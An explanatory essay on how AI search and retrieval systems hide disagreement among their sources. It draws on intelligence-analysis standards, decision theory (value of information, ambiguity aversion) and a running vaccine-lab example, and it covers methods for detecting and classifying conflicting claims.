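# How AI systems should report disagreement among their sources

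## How AI systems lose disagreement among their sources

Many AI systems draw on several sources to answer a question. A source can be a document, a person, an agency, a sensor, another AI model or anything else that supplies a claim or a probability. Sources often contradict one another, yet the system usually returns one answer, sometimes with one number for its confidence. Intelligence agencies and statisticians worked on contradictory sources long before language models existed, but the problem is now an everyday one because search engines write answers as well as list pages. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes this change as a move from choosing among relevant sources to reading a single answer in one voice.

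Suppose two laboratories test a batch of vaccine. Lab A puts the probability of contamination at 0.9 and Lab B puts it at 0.1. The manufacturer trusts the labs equally, so its AI system takes the average and reports that contamination is 50% likely. For a second batch, both labs give 0.5, and the system again reports 50%. The overseer, the person who must approve, reject or act on what the system reports, gets identical reports even though the labs disagreed about the first batch and agreed about the second.

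Suppose Lab A's equipment turns out to have been dirty that day. Without Lab A's result, the figure for the first batch falls to 0.1. If the fault was Lab B's instead, the figure rises to 0.9. The figure for the second batch stays at 0.5 whichever lab is excluded. Calling the labs might therefore settle the first case and would probably do little for the second, but the overseer has no way of knowing that. Whether the call is worth making depends on how much harm a bad release, a wasted batch and a delay would each do.

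Sources conflict when they give answers to the same question that cannot all be true, or clearly different probabilities for the same claim. The two labs conflict, though neither has necessarily made a mistake, since they may have tested different vials. By averaging their results, the system collapsed the conflict, which means it turned two inputs into one output from which nobody can recover the disagreement.

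### From sources to answer

Most systems that answer from documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component retrieves documents likely to contain the answer, and the system puts them into one prompt with the question. A language model then reads the documents, combines what it finds and writes an answer with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes commercial AI search products in roughly these terms. Some systems then compute a score for the answer. None of these steps requires the model to compare the documents with one another.

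In September 2025, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (*ConflictScore*, 2026) asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, "Should we all get vaccinated?" It retrieved several reliable documents and answered, "Yes, it is strongly recommended that everyone gets vaccinated." Two of the documents supported that sentence and two contradicted it, and the answer left out exceptions such as allergies. The problem was the word "everyone", and one more sentence would have fixed it without presenting vaccination as an open controversy.

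Liu and colleagues chose that single query to illustrate a metric for how well answers acknowledge conflict. They also cite an earlier finding that a quarter of unambiguous open-domain questions bring back contradictory evidence, so systems often have the opportunity to fail in this way. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measured the share of debate questions on which a system's answer contained no statements for one of the two sides. For "deep research" products, which search repeatedly and write long reports, the share was 54.7% with GPT-5 and 94.8% with Microsoft's Copilot. Those figures describe only the text of the answers, so they do not establish that the sources behind each answer disagreed.

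### Where the disagreement goes

An AI system can miss Lab B's report before the language model reads anything, because the search may not fetch it. An audit of Reddit Answers, which writes answers from Reddit discussions, shows how much the answers depend on the search. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, asked it 10,000 questions three times each. For questions from large communities, when two runs fetched the same posts, the answers were nearly identical 89.6% of the time. When the runs fetched different posts, the answers were nearly identical in only one of 8,657 pairs. The writing stage added almost no variation of its own. The researchers had distilled each question from a real post, but the search found that post for only 35.7% of the questions from large communities.

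The system drops more material when it chooses what to use from the discussions it has fetched. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of everything in those discussions but 0.53% of what Reddit Answers selected. An unpopular comment may be wrong or rude, and the audit did not check whether the missing ones contradicted the answers. Still, a system that relies this heavily on popularity will lose correct but unpopular sources as well as bad ones, and a better writing model cannot recover them.

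Even when both lab reports reach the model, it may just follow one of them. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) gave six small open-weight models 920 yes/no health questions, each with one document that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it. Swapping the order of the documents changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of the answers, depending on the model, even though the order is not evidence for either answer. Mean accuracy was 82.5% with the correct document first and 71.4% with it second. The models could only answer yes or no, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have mentioned the conflict if free to do so.

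*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) also found a preference for whatever comes first, across seven models and 5,781 examples. It found traces of the conflict in the models' internal activity too, which suggests that a model can represent a contradiction without reporting it in its answer. Research agents have a related weakness. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested them by leaving all the truthful records in place and adding one ordinary-looking document that directly states a conflicting value. The agents did not consistently reconcile the underlying records when this easy answer was available.

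Blending is harder to spot than omission because every source appears to be represented. From the two lab reports, a model might write, "Tests indicate possible contamination." But Lab A found stronger evidence of contamination than that suggests, and Lab B found evidence against it. The Australian research centre ADM+S, reporting on a study of Google's AI summaries, warns that combining several sources into one narrative makes it harder to see where a claim came from. Reddit Answers shows this effect on a large scale, making one person's experience sound like general knowledge. Goyal and colleagues found that words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the text in the comments it quoted but 0.06% of the answers it built from them.

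Averaging is the most obvious way for a number to hide a conflict between sources, but a model's own confidence can hide one too. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, confidence often depended on which document the model's answer followed. Adding a misleading document to a correct one made the models less certain, as it should. But when the models started with the misleading document and the researchers placed a correct one in front of it, four of the six became more certain, even though the two documents contradicted each other.

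*NOVA* (2026) does a version of this deliberately. When the retrieved passages contradict each other, its method trains the model to rely on what it learned in training and to base its confidence on that. The paper defends this as a cautious trade-off, which is reasonable as far as overconfidence is concerned. But in the case of the two labs, the confidence score would reflect what the model remembers about vaccine batches in general.

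A disagreement that survives all this can still be lost in the next summary. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five language models to reword sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports while keeping the meaning. In one case, a report had offered lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase gave it as the explanation. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the expressed certainty as to lower it. In the medical text, repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse. One Claude 4.5 model had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. People agree rather poorly about which of two sentences sounds more certain, so the exact rates are imprecise, but this is less likely to explain why most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

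Searching the web also seems to make AI answers less cautious, though the evidence is mixed. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to 11,000 real search queries. Tentative words such as "perhaps" were 40% rarer when GPT-4o-mini searched the web than when it answered unaided, and 60% rarer in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its results page. Some of that drop may be justified, since a model has less reason to hedge after looking something up. Reddit Answers, however, hedged 17% more than the comments it quoted. Hedging is also a poor substitute for reporting a conflict, since "the batch may be contaminated" fits both of the vaccine batches equally well.

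### Likelihood, analytic confidence and the confidence score

The 50% in the two reports is a likelihood, a judgment of how probable the claim is. Analytic confidence is how well founded that judgment is. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) requires all US intelligence agencies to distinguish the two. Under its *Analytic Standards* (2015), analysts state likelihood on a fixed scale, where 45 to 55% is a "roughly even chance", and base confidence on factors such as the quantity and quality of the source material. They must not state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

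On that scale, both batches have a roughly even chance of contamination. For the first batch, an analyst could add a second sentence saying that confidence is low because two equally trusted labs contradict each other.

Likelihood and confidence are harder to separate in practice. National Intelligence University (2024), in a paper with information up to April 2019, complained that the same factors affect both judgments, that agencies defined confidence differently, and that analysts seemed to default to "moderate". In its example, which uses two invented countries, "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia" makes sense with moderate confidence, but "almost certainly" does not make sense with low confidence, because nobody can be nearly sure of something on poor grounds. A likelihood near fifty per cent can rest on excellent evidence or on none, so it most needs an explanation beside it.

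AI systems generally attach a single confidence score to an answer, often without indicating which of the two it is meant to be, and it may be neither. In *PassiveQA* (2026), "confidence" is the similarity between the question and the best-matching passage. A second passage could contradict the first without changing that score, though the system does compute a separate conflict score.

Even scores that come from the model itself measure different things. *Not One Belief* (2026) distinguishes the confidence a model states from P(True), the probability it assigns to its answer being true, and from sequence likelihood, the probability of the answer's exact wording. It cites an earlier finding that sequence likelihood can rise when a user talks the model from a right answer into a wrong one.

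Engineers usually judge such scores by calibration, checking whether claims given 50% turn out true about half the time. This test is sensible, but it can't detect this problem. If half of all batches like the first and half of all batches like the second turn out to be contaminated, "50%" is perfectly calibrated for both.

### Conflict, ignorance and the model's memory

In the second batch, both labs might have said 0.5 because the samples spoiled in transit and neither learned anything. Or both might have run every test they had and know from experience that this pattern of results goes with contamination half the time. The first case is ignorance, a lack of evidence for any particular answer, and is a reason to get a fresh sample. Conflict, which is strong evidence for incompatible answers, is a reason to find out first why the labs differ. A reader who sees only "50%" can't tell whether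 it reflects ignorance or conflict, or is the right answer.

Besides the retrieved documents, a language model draws on what it learned in training. It might discount Lab A because it learned that contamination is very rare at this manufacturer. Researchers call a contradiction between two retrieved documents an inter-context conflict, and one between a document and the model's training a context-memory conflict. Both *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) and *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) use these terms, along with intra-memory conflict, which means that a model gives different answers to reworded versions of the same question.

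In May 2024 a search engine advised its users to add glue to pizza sauce, based on a joke in a forum thread. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, use the episode as an example of context-memory conflict. The answer was faithful to the page, but in their view the model knew enough to reject it. Their experiments suggest that a wrong context can easily keep a model from using what it knows. When they gave a model a wrong context for questions it could answer correctly on its own, it was right only 8.2% of the time, even though it was free to use its own knowledge. The figure rose to 67.0% when the model wrote down what it knew as notes before answering. Unlike a conflict between two documents, which anyone can find by rereading them, a conflict between a document and the model's knowledge leaves no record unless the system elicits that knowledge separately.

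Detecting a conflict does not show which side is right. Pham and Tran examined AdaCAD, a method that gives retrieved text more weight the more it changes the model's predicted words. When the retrieved text was wrong, AdaCAD gave it almost the same average weight whether the model alone would have been right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). Similarly, the gap between the labs' figures of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.8 whichever lab made the mistake.

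### Three traditions

Intelligence analysts mostly deal with disagreement by writing it down. They use structured techniques to compare rival explanations with the evidence and to record who dissents and why. ODNI also requires them to tell their readers about significant disagreements between agencies.

Bayesian fusion starts with a prior probability that a claim is true and updates it based on how probable each source's report would be if the claim were true and if it were false. An opinion pool is a simpler method, a formula that combines several probabilities for the same claim into a single probability. The most familiar example is the average, which produced "50% likely".

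Evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, lets a source leave part of its belief uncommitted. For example, a lab with a spoiled sample can report that it doesn't know the result instead of giving a 50-50 judgment. Combining two sources also produces a separate measure of how much they contradict each other. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) applies a related method of combining evidence to conflicting retrieved documents.

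## When a single probability is enough and when it is not

An overseer who has to ship or recall the first vaccine batch today and trusts the two labs equally has good reason to act on the average of their estimates. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, make the best case for reporting a single number in such situations. They argue that choosing between actions always reduces a range of probabilities to a single probability, whether or not anyone states it. Their example is the debate before the raid on Osama bin Laden.

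### The Abbottabad estimates

In spring 2011, President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. According to the accounts that Friedman and Zeckhauser collected, the leader of the CIA team hunting bin Laden said 95%, and Michael Morell, a senior CIA official, said 60%. Most of the others said about 80%, though some said 40% or even 30%. Obama complained that the discussion had given him "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

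Friedman and Zeckhauser think his estimate was too low. The average of 40, 60, 80 and 95 is 69%. The lowest estimate also came from a "Red Team" told to doubt the evidence, so it deserved less weight than the others. In a radio interview on WUSF (2014), Friedman said the clearest report would have been a weighted average of people's views, with a separate statement of their confidence.

The economist John Kay, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, disputes this reading of Obama's remark. He thinks Obama was acknowledging that he would have to decide without knowing who was in the compound, not estimating a probability of 0.5. Kay may well be right about Obama, but this weakens the argument for a single number less, because a president weighing a raid that might find nobody still needs some idea of how likely that is.

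### Why a range implies a single probability

Suppose an analyst finds the 40% and 80% estimates equally plausible. Friedman and Zeckhauser compare her to someone who wins a prize if she draws a red marble from one of two urns. One urn has 40% red marbles and the other has 80%, and she cannot tell which is which. Her chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 60%. If she bets as though it were lower, she is treating the 40% urn as more likely, which contradicts her belief that the two estimates are equally plausible. If she finds the higher estimate twice as credible, she can imagine two urns with 80% red marbles and one with 40%, and her chance rises to 67%.

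"Between 40% and 80%" and "60%" should lead a decision maker to the same bet, unless she knows more about which part of the range is plausible. Widening the range or shading the estimate to be on the safe side doesn't help. A cautious analyst would give a lower probability that bin Laden is in the compound but a higher probability of a terrorist attack, and the reader couldn't tell how much of either figure was caution. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that decision makers may want to avoid risk, but think this preference should apply to the outcomes, not the probabilities.

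The argument holds only if everybody has seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser give an example in which two analysts both start from a 5% chance that one country will attack another. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. An average of 35% would be too low, since either analyst would presumably have gone higher after seeing the other's evidence. This was probably not a problem in the Abbottabad debate, because Morell said they were all looking at the same intelligence.

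The two labs may have tested different vials, so their figures may not meet the condition. The urn argument applies if the overseer believes that one lab's figure is sound and the other comes from a fault, but cannot tell which is which. The calculations below use that assumption.

### One estimate and its responsiveness

Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts report one estimate together with its responsiveness, which is how far the estimate could move if they received obtainable new information. Analysts would first fix a period, such as a month, and then say what they might learn in that time and what their estimate would then be.

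They illustrate this with three reports that Obama might have received, all putting the chance that bin Laden was there at 70%. In the first, the analysts have run out of ways to collect information, and further study is equally likely to leave their estimate at 60%, 70% or 80% by the end of the month. In the second, new information has a 75% chance of raising the estimate to 80%, a 20% chance of lowering it to 50%, and a 5% chance of ruling bin Laden out. In the third, there is a 35% chance of proving that he is there, a 15% chance of proving that he isn't, and a 50% chance of learning nothing. Waiting is most attractive in the third case and least attractive in the first, but Obama could not have told the cases apart from the 70% alone.

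In every report, the possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average 70%. They have to, because analysts who expect their estimate to rise should raise it already. The same rule can be used to check any statement about how far an estimate might move, including one from an AI system. The estimate for the first vaccine batch passes this check because it is 0.5 and is equally likely to move to 0.9 or 0.1.

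*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) argues that the timing of the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound was decided by responsiveness, meaning how much new information could be expected to change an estimate. In autumn 2010 Obama asked for more ways to collect information about the compound. By the following spring officials had exhausted the feasible ones, and each week of delay gave the occupants more chance to notice the surveillance or leave. The evidence was still circumstantial and the advisers still disagreed, but they were unlikely to learn much more by waiting.

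President Bush had faced the opposite situation in 2007, over a suspected reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. The analysts were more certain than they would be about Abbottabad, and they agreed more closely. But they thought the reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material, so further study would do little harm, and Bush chose not to strike. Israel destroyed the site later that year. Whether to wait therefore depends on what new information could change and how much harm the delay would do, and the amount of disagreement does not determine either.

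The 2017 paper also gives disagreement a larger role than the earlier one. It divides analytic confidence into the reliability of the evidence, responsiveness, and the "range of reasonable opinion", meaning how widely plausible views differ. It recounts that Obama asked why one adviser had said 95% and Morell 60%. Morell explained that the counterterrorism officials trusted their methods after recent successes, while his own work on Iraq's supposed weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. By Morell's account, this exchange was important in framing the president's choice. Obama could not have asked the question if his advisers had given him only an average.

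### What an audit is worth

In the vaccine case, suppose a recall costs 40, in whatever units the manufacturer uses, shipping a contaminated batch costs 100, and shipping a clean batch costs nothing. The overseer can also commission an audit, which costs 5 and shows which lab's figure is correct.

Without the audit, the overseer should recall either batch, because shipping it has an expected loss of 0.5 × 100, or 50, and recalling it costs 40. The score of 50% is all she needs for that choice, as Friedman and Zeckhauser would predict.

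The audit helps with the first batch but not the second. If it supports Lab A's figure of 0.9 for the first batch, shipping would have an expected loss of 90, so the overseer recalls the batch at a cost of 40. If it supports Lab B's figure of 0.1, she ships, with an expected loss of 10. The two results are equally likely, so her expected loss, including 5 for the audit, is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 + 5 = 30. She will recall the second batch whichever lab the audit supports, so auditing it would add 5 to her loss without changing her decision.

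| Expected loss | First batch (0.9 and 0.1) | Second batch (0.5 and 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ship now | 50 | 50 |
| Recall now | 40 | 40 |
| Audit, then decide | 30 | 45 |

The value of information is how much the expected loss falls if the overseer learns a given fact before deciding. Leaving aside the price of the audit, it is 15 for the first batch and 0 for the second. The audit would be worth buying for the first batch even if it failed to reach a conclusion half the time, because the expected loss would then be 37.5, which is less than the cost of an immediate recall.

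The overseer can therefore use a bare score to choose an action now, but not to decide whether to investigate first. Friedman and Zeckhauser concede in a footnote to the 2015 article that "between 0 and 100 per cent" and "50 per cent" are equivalent for choosing among current options, but that the first may lead a decision maker to seek more intelligence. Their full proposal handles the two batches well. For the first batch, a system could report, "50%; an audit would move this to 90% or 10%, with equal probability." The overseer could make the right choice from that sentence without knowing that there were two labs.

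But to write that sentence, the system has to know that an audit is possible and what it might find. A system that has read two lab reports often won't know either of these things, but the overseer may. If she does, and she sees the figures 0.9 and 0.1, she can work out the value of an audit herself.

### When the overseer trusts one source more

The overseer may also know something about the labs that the system doesn't. Suppose she gives an 80% chance that Lab A's figure is the sound one. Her probability of contamination is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74, which she can calculate only if she has the two labs' separate figures.

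Here the extra information doesn't change her immediate choice, because she would recall the batch at either 0.5 or 0.74. If she instead puts the same trust in Lab B, her probability is 0.26, and shipping has an expected loss of 26, compared with 40 for a recall. By her own beliefs she should then ship the batch, but she would recall it if she acted on the system's 50%.

The value of the audit also depends on her trust in Lab A. At 80% trust, it lowers her expected loss only from 40 to 39, including the loss from the audit itself. But it is worthwhile whenever her trust is between 10% and about 83%, so an overseer with only a rough idea of which lab is better can still be sure that she should investigate.

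Friedman and Zeckhauser would rather have the analysts do the weighting. They argue that someone has to judge who is credible, and that a president has less training in this than the analysts do and may hardly know the people advising him. They suggest appointing a "synthesizer" whose only job is to judge how plausible the different estimates are. The argument is good when the person or system combining the estimates has better information about the sources, but weaker for an AI system that has the two reports and no information that Lab B mixed up its samples last year.

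Sources that expect their estimates to be averaged may also exaggerate to move the average toward their own view. Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that analysts who detect this should give the exaggerator less weight, and that advisers already have the same temptation. However, an overseer who receives only the average cannot detect the exaggeration.

### Guarding against the worst case

Now suppose that a recall costs 60 and no audit is available. At a probability of 0.5, shipping has an expected loss of 50, so an overseer who goes by the average ships both batches. But an overseer who wants protection against the worst case uses Lab A's 0.9 for the first batch, which gives an expected loss of 90, so she recalls it. She ships the second batch because 0.5 is the only figure she has for it. The disagreement changes her decision even though there is nothing left to investigate, which is a mistake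 according to the urn argument.

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes the kind of preference behind her choice. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from the urn with the known ratio. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn fits these choices. To prefer the known urn for red, a person must think that red has less than a 50% chance in the other one, and likewise for black, but the two chances have to add up to 100%.

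Ellsberg attributed the pattern to ambiguity, a quality of the information behind a probability. He wrote that ambiguity can be high even when there is plenty of information, particularly when opinion and evidence conflict. Economists call the preference for known odds "ambiguity aversion". Ellsberg found that many people kept this preference after careful thought, including Leonard Savage, whose axioms it violates.

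He also proposed a rule that would produce such choices. It scores each action as ρ × (its expected result on the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (its worst expected result on any reasonable estimate), where ρ runs from 0 to 1 and measures confidence in the best estimate. In terms of losses, shipping the first batch scores 50ρ + 90(1 − ρ), and a recall scores 60 regardless. The overseer should recall if ρ is below 0.75, so moderate doubts about the average are enough to justify a recall.

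Ellsberg imagined an exasperated critic asking, "Why are you double-counting the 'worst' possibilities?" when the average already includes Lab A's 0.9 at the weight the overseer thinks it deserves. His cautious decision maker replies that she would bet pennies on her best guess. With a lot at stake, she prefers an action whose result depends less on that guess, provided its average result is not much worse. Ellsberg did not claim that this settles the matter, but he refused to call the behaviour irrational and said that he behaved this way himself.

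*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if following the strict version of the rule, which amounts to setting ρ at zero. Such a person chooses the action whose lowest expected utility across a set of probabilities is highest. Under one of the axioms, a person who likes two gambles equally must like a mixture of them at least as much. In the unknown urn, the chance of winning a bet on red or a bet on black is unknown, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them guarantees a 50% chance of winning.

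The set in the theorem comes from a person's own preferences, so the result does not show that the overseer should use 0.1 and 0.9 as her set. She might reasonably consider both labs' figures too extreme and settle on 0.3 to 0.7. Shipping would then have a worst expected loss of 70, which is less than a recall cost of 75, so she would ship. Treating the reported figures as the limits of what is reasonable is a further judgment that somebody has to defend.

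### Keeping the whole set of probabilities

Philosophers have reached a similar position by asking what two equally competent people should do when they disagree. Elkin and Wheeler, in *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, argue that both people should often become less certain, which an average cannot express. They recommend that both adopt the whole set of probabilities. Each person should then pay no more than the lowest probability in the set for a bet that returns 1 if the claim is true, and sell such a bet for no less than the highest. With the labs' figures, the overseer would buy the bet at 0.1 or less, sell it at 0.9 or more, and do neither in between.

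Elkin and Wheeler's main objection to averaging probabilities is that it can lose something everyone agreed on. In their example, one forecaster gives a 0.4 probability to rain tomorrow and a 0.2 probability to a biased coin landing heads today. The other gives 0.55 and 0.6. Both are sure that the coin has nothing to do with the weather. But if they average their probabilities for every combination of coin and weather, the chance of rain comes out at about 51% after heads and 45% after tails. They should then pay to learn how the coin landed, which Elkin and Wheeler call absurd.

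A defender of averaging can reply that if the average expresses doubt about which forecaster is right, the coin really is informative about rain, because heads is evidence for the second forecaster, who also thinks rain more likely. Elkin and Wheeler accept this reasoning in another of their examples, where two people discover that they have opposite beliefs about the contents of two identical urns, so a draw from one becomes evidence about the other. The objection therefore applies only when the forecasters still consider the coin irrelevant after learning of their disagreement. It is a good reason to avoid averaging mechanically across several related questions, but it does not apply to a single question about one batch of vaccine.

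The overseer also cannot decide from the set alone. At a recall cost of 60, she should ship if the probability is 0.1 and recall if it is 0.9, so she needs a further rule, such as using the average or the worst case.

### The case against worst-case rules

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, defend expected utility by showing that ambiguity aversion can lead people to reverse their choices when they learn something between decisions. In their example, an urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. A player who judges each bet by its worst case prefers "red or yellow", which has exactly a two-thirds chance, to "black or yellow", which might have only one third. She then learns that the ball is not yellow and may change her colour. She switches to black, because red might now have no chance at all, while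 black has at least one third.

The switch leaves her with the "black or yellow" bet that she rejected at the start. If she paid a small fee for the chance to hold "red or yellow", she is worse off, whichever ball is drawn, than if she had taken "black or yellow" for free. If she foresees the switch, she will prefer not to learn whether the ball is yellow, and might even pay to avoid finding out. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also show that a player who forces herself to stick to her original plans may let money she has already spent affect her choice. They suspect that people prefer known odds out of a habit from situations where an opponent can rig the odds, and misapply that habit to urns that nobody has rigged.

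*Two out of three ain't bad*, a reply by Siniscalchi, argues that these results are trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. Someone who turns down free information may be giving up its benefits to hold herself to a plan. That makes the behaviour understandable, but turning down information is an odd thing to recommend to an overseer who wants to know about a disagreement mainly because she might investigate it.

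The strict worst-case rule performs badly on this point in the two-lab case. If a recall costs 60 and the audit again costs 5, the audit reduces the expected loss from 50 to 40. But an overseer who follows the worst-case rule refuses the audit, because if Lab A turns out to be right, she will pay 65 for the audit and the recall, when she could recall now for 60. Under Ellsberg's milder rule, she commissions the audit whenever ρ, her confidence in the average, is above 0.2.

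This doesn't require an overseer to be neutral about ambiguity, but it is a strong reason not to build a worst-case rule into the reported probability. If a system reported 90% for the first batch to be safe, it would mislead an overseer facing a vaccine shortage, because her worst case might be a recall of good vaccine. If the system reports both 90% and 10%, she can apply whichever rule she is prepared to defend.

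### A test for decision-relevant disagreement

Whether a disagreement matters to a decision depends on how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as on the probabilities the sources give. For a choice between two actions, the overseer can check this in four steps.

1. Find the probability at which the better action changes. For the vaccine, this is the cost of a recall divided by the cost of shipping a contaminated batch, so 0.4 at the original costs and 0.6 at the higher recall cost.
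2. See whether the sources fall on both sides of it. With labs at 0.9 and 0.6 and a threshold of 0.4, every weighting leads to a recall, and so does the worst-case rule. A single number is enough, provided the labs worked from the same evidence. If they didn't, their results taken together may point to a probability outside the range of their separate figures.
3. If they do fall on both sides, compare what an investigation would save with what it would cost, including the delay. Labs at 0.45 and 0.35 disagree across the 0.4 threshold, but finding out which is right would save only 2.5, half the price of the audit.
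4. If no investigation is worthwhile, ask whether different degrees of trust in the sources, or a wish to guard against the worst case, would change the action. Also check for a rule that requires agreement. Most US criminal juries can convict only by unanimous vote, and a manufacturer that required a pass from both labs would have to hold the first batch whatever the average was.

An AI system can rarely complete these steps alone, because it may not know what a recall costs, whether anyone can audit a lab, or how much the overseer trusts each lab. Without those facts, it cannot tell whether 50% is enough, so it should also give her the separate estimates of 0.9 and 0.1.

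## Finding disagreements and deciding which to show

Disagreement is easy to see when two labs send one figure each, but a system that has fetched ten web pages has to look for it in texts that weren't written to be compared. It then has to work out why the sources differ. The overseer should hear about two labs that reached opposite results, but she rarely needs to hear about a web page three years out of date.

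### Finding the conflicting claims

The safest way to start is to answer the question from each source separately. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) defines a question as having conflicting evidence if a person or model who sees one source at a time arrives at different answers. Reading the sources separately also prevents the order effects that Han and colleagues found, where a model favoured whichever document came first.

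But one answer per source is too coarse. If the summary of Lab A's report gives 0.9 and the table on its last page gives 0.09, the system will pick one and miss the contradiction. Lab B may also accept Lab A's statement that the vials arrived sealed but reject its contamination figure, and a single answer can't record both. The system should therefore split each source into single claims, each with one subject, one value and a pointer to the original sentence, and compare claims within a source as well as between sources.

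Next, the system merges claims that mean the same thing. A program that compares text literally will count "April 1912" and "Wednesday 10th April 1912" as two answers to the question of when the Titanic set sail. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) treats them as one answer at two levels of detail. The paper's search results for that question also include 11 April, the day the ship anchored at Queenstown in Ireland. The system should discard that date because it answers a different question.

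Many systems look for paraphrases with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place sentences with similar meanings close together. But a sentence and its denial are also close together, so a system that merges claims by similarity could treat "the batch is contaminated" and "the batch is not contaminated" as a single claim. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 facts from the database Wikidata and generated a paraphrase, a contradiction and an unrelated sentence for each. A small embedding model put all three kinds in one cluster, and a larger one only partly separated them. Ye and colleagues train one encoder to recognise the topic and another to recognise factual agreement. On their own test set, this raised F1, a score that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms, from 71.2 with a plain prompt to 84.3.

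A language model can make the comparison instead, but the work grows quickly, because five documents form 10 pairs and ten form 45. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a small classifier for the clear cases and a language model only when the classifier is unsure. On a test set with planted conflicts, this reduced the cost by 62%, or roughly four cents a question. However, it missed about one conflict in seven, and its accuracy was 90.8%, compared with 95.1% for the language model alone. That saving is too small to justify missing a contaminated batch.

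Before treating two values as incompatible, the system also has to record the date, scope and definition behind each. Google's snippets for "When did Toyota first come?" give 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years. Cattan and colleagues read the full articles and found that the years referred to different events, such as the start of different company divisions and the release of the first cars. Similarly, the world's biggest airport is King Fahd in Saudi Arabia by land area and Atlanta by passenger numbers. One model in the same study gave 258 visitors to the International Space Station as of May 2022 and "over 260" from another page as if the sources disagreed, when the number had gone up.

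Two more fields are worth storing with each claim: whether its sources agree, and whether any disagreement affects the answer. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), a test for research agents, marks the sources behind its reference answers as consistent, divergent or single. The "single" label stops a system from presenting one source as agreement, although two consistent sources may also be one source if the second copied the first. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) prompts the model to identify the conflicting passages, summarise the disagreement and judge whether it affects the answer. This removes disputes about side issues, but it doesn't establish whether the conflict matters to the overseer's decision.

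### How often retrieved sources conflict

Liu, Ning and colleagues took 1,510 questions that an earlier dataset marked as unambiguous, ran each through Google and asked a crowd worker whether the results, up to ten per question, supported more than one answer. The results supported more than one answer for about 25% of the questions, and at least three for 10%. Questions beginning with "how" produced conflicts almost 40% of the time, compared with about 20% for "who".

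The workers read only search snippets, so the figure probably includes some false conflicts like the Toyota one, though snippets can also cut off the text that shows a real conflict. Only one worker judged each question. When one of the researchers rechecked 50 questions, the researcher's and workers' judgments of whether there was a conflict had a Cohen's kappa of 0.615, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The true rate could easily be noticeably higher or lower than 25%.

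Sources conflict far more often when the question is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues' detector found conflicts for about 68% of 1,000 ambiguous questions. In many of those cases, the sources presumably answered different versions of the question.

An answer can apparently be correct even though the system ignored evidence against it. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant, a product in daily use. All of them had passed an automatic check for correctness, but in 32 (12.5%) the assistant had met a conflict and not acknowledged it. The real share is probably higher, because the evaluation stopped at the first fault it found in an answer, and 112 answers failed on their citations before they could be checked for conflicts. Of the 144 that were checked,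 22% failed.

### Five kinds of disagreement

Cattan and colleagues argue that the right response depends on why the sources differ. They sort questions into five categories, each with its own expected response.

| Category | Example question | What the sources contain | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | "10th April 1912" and "April 1912" | Answer directly, without hedging |
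| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Bus lanes can make the bus faster; US commuters get to work faster by car | Combine the answers, without presenting a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Small studies found weight loss and lower insulin needs; another source advises against it | Report the disagreement and summarise each side neutrally |
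| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | 35, 37 and 38 | Give the most recent figure, with older ones optional |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | 4 April 2017 and 30 May 2017 | Ignore the wrong source |

To separate complementary information from conflicting opinions, they ask whether one person could reasonably agree with all the answers at once.

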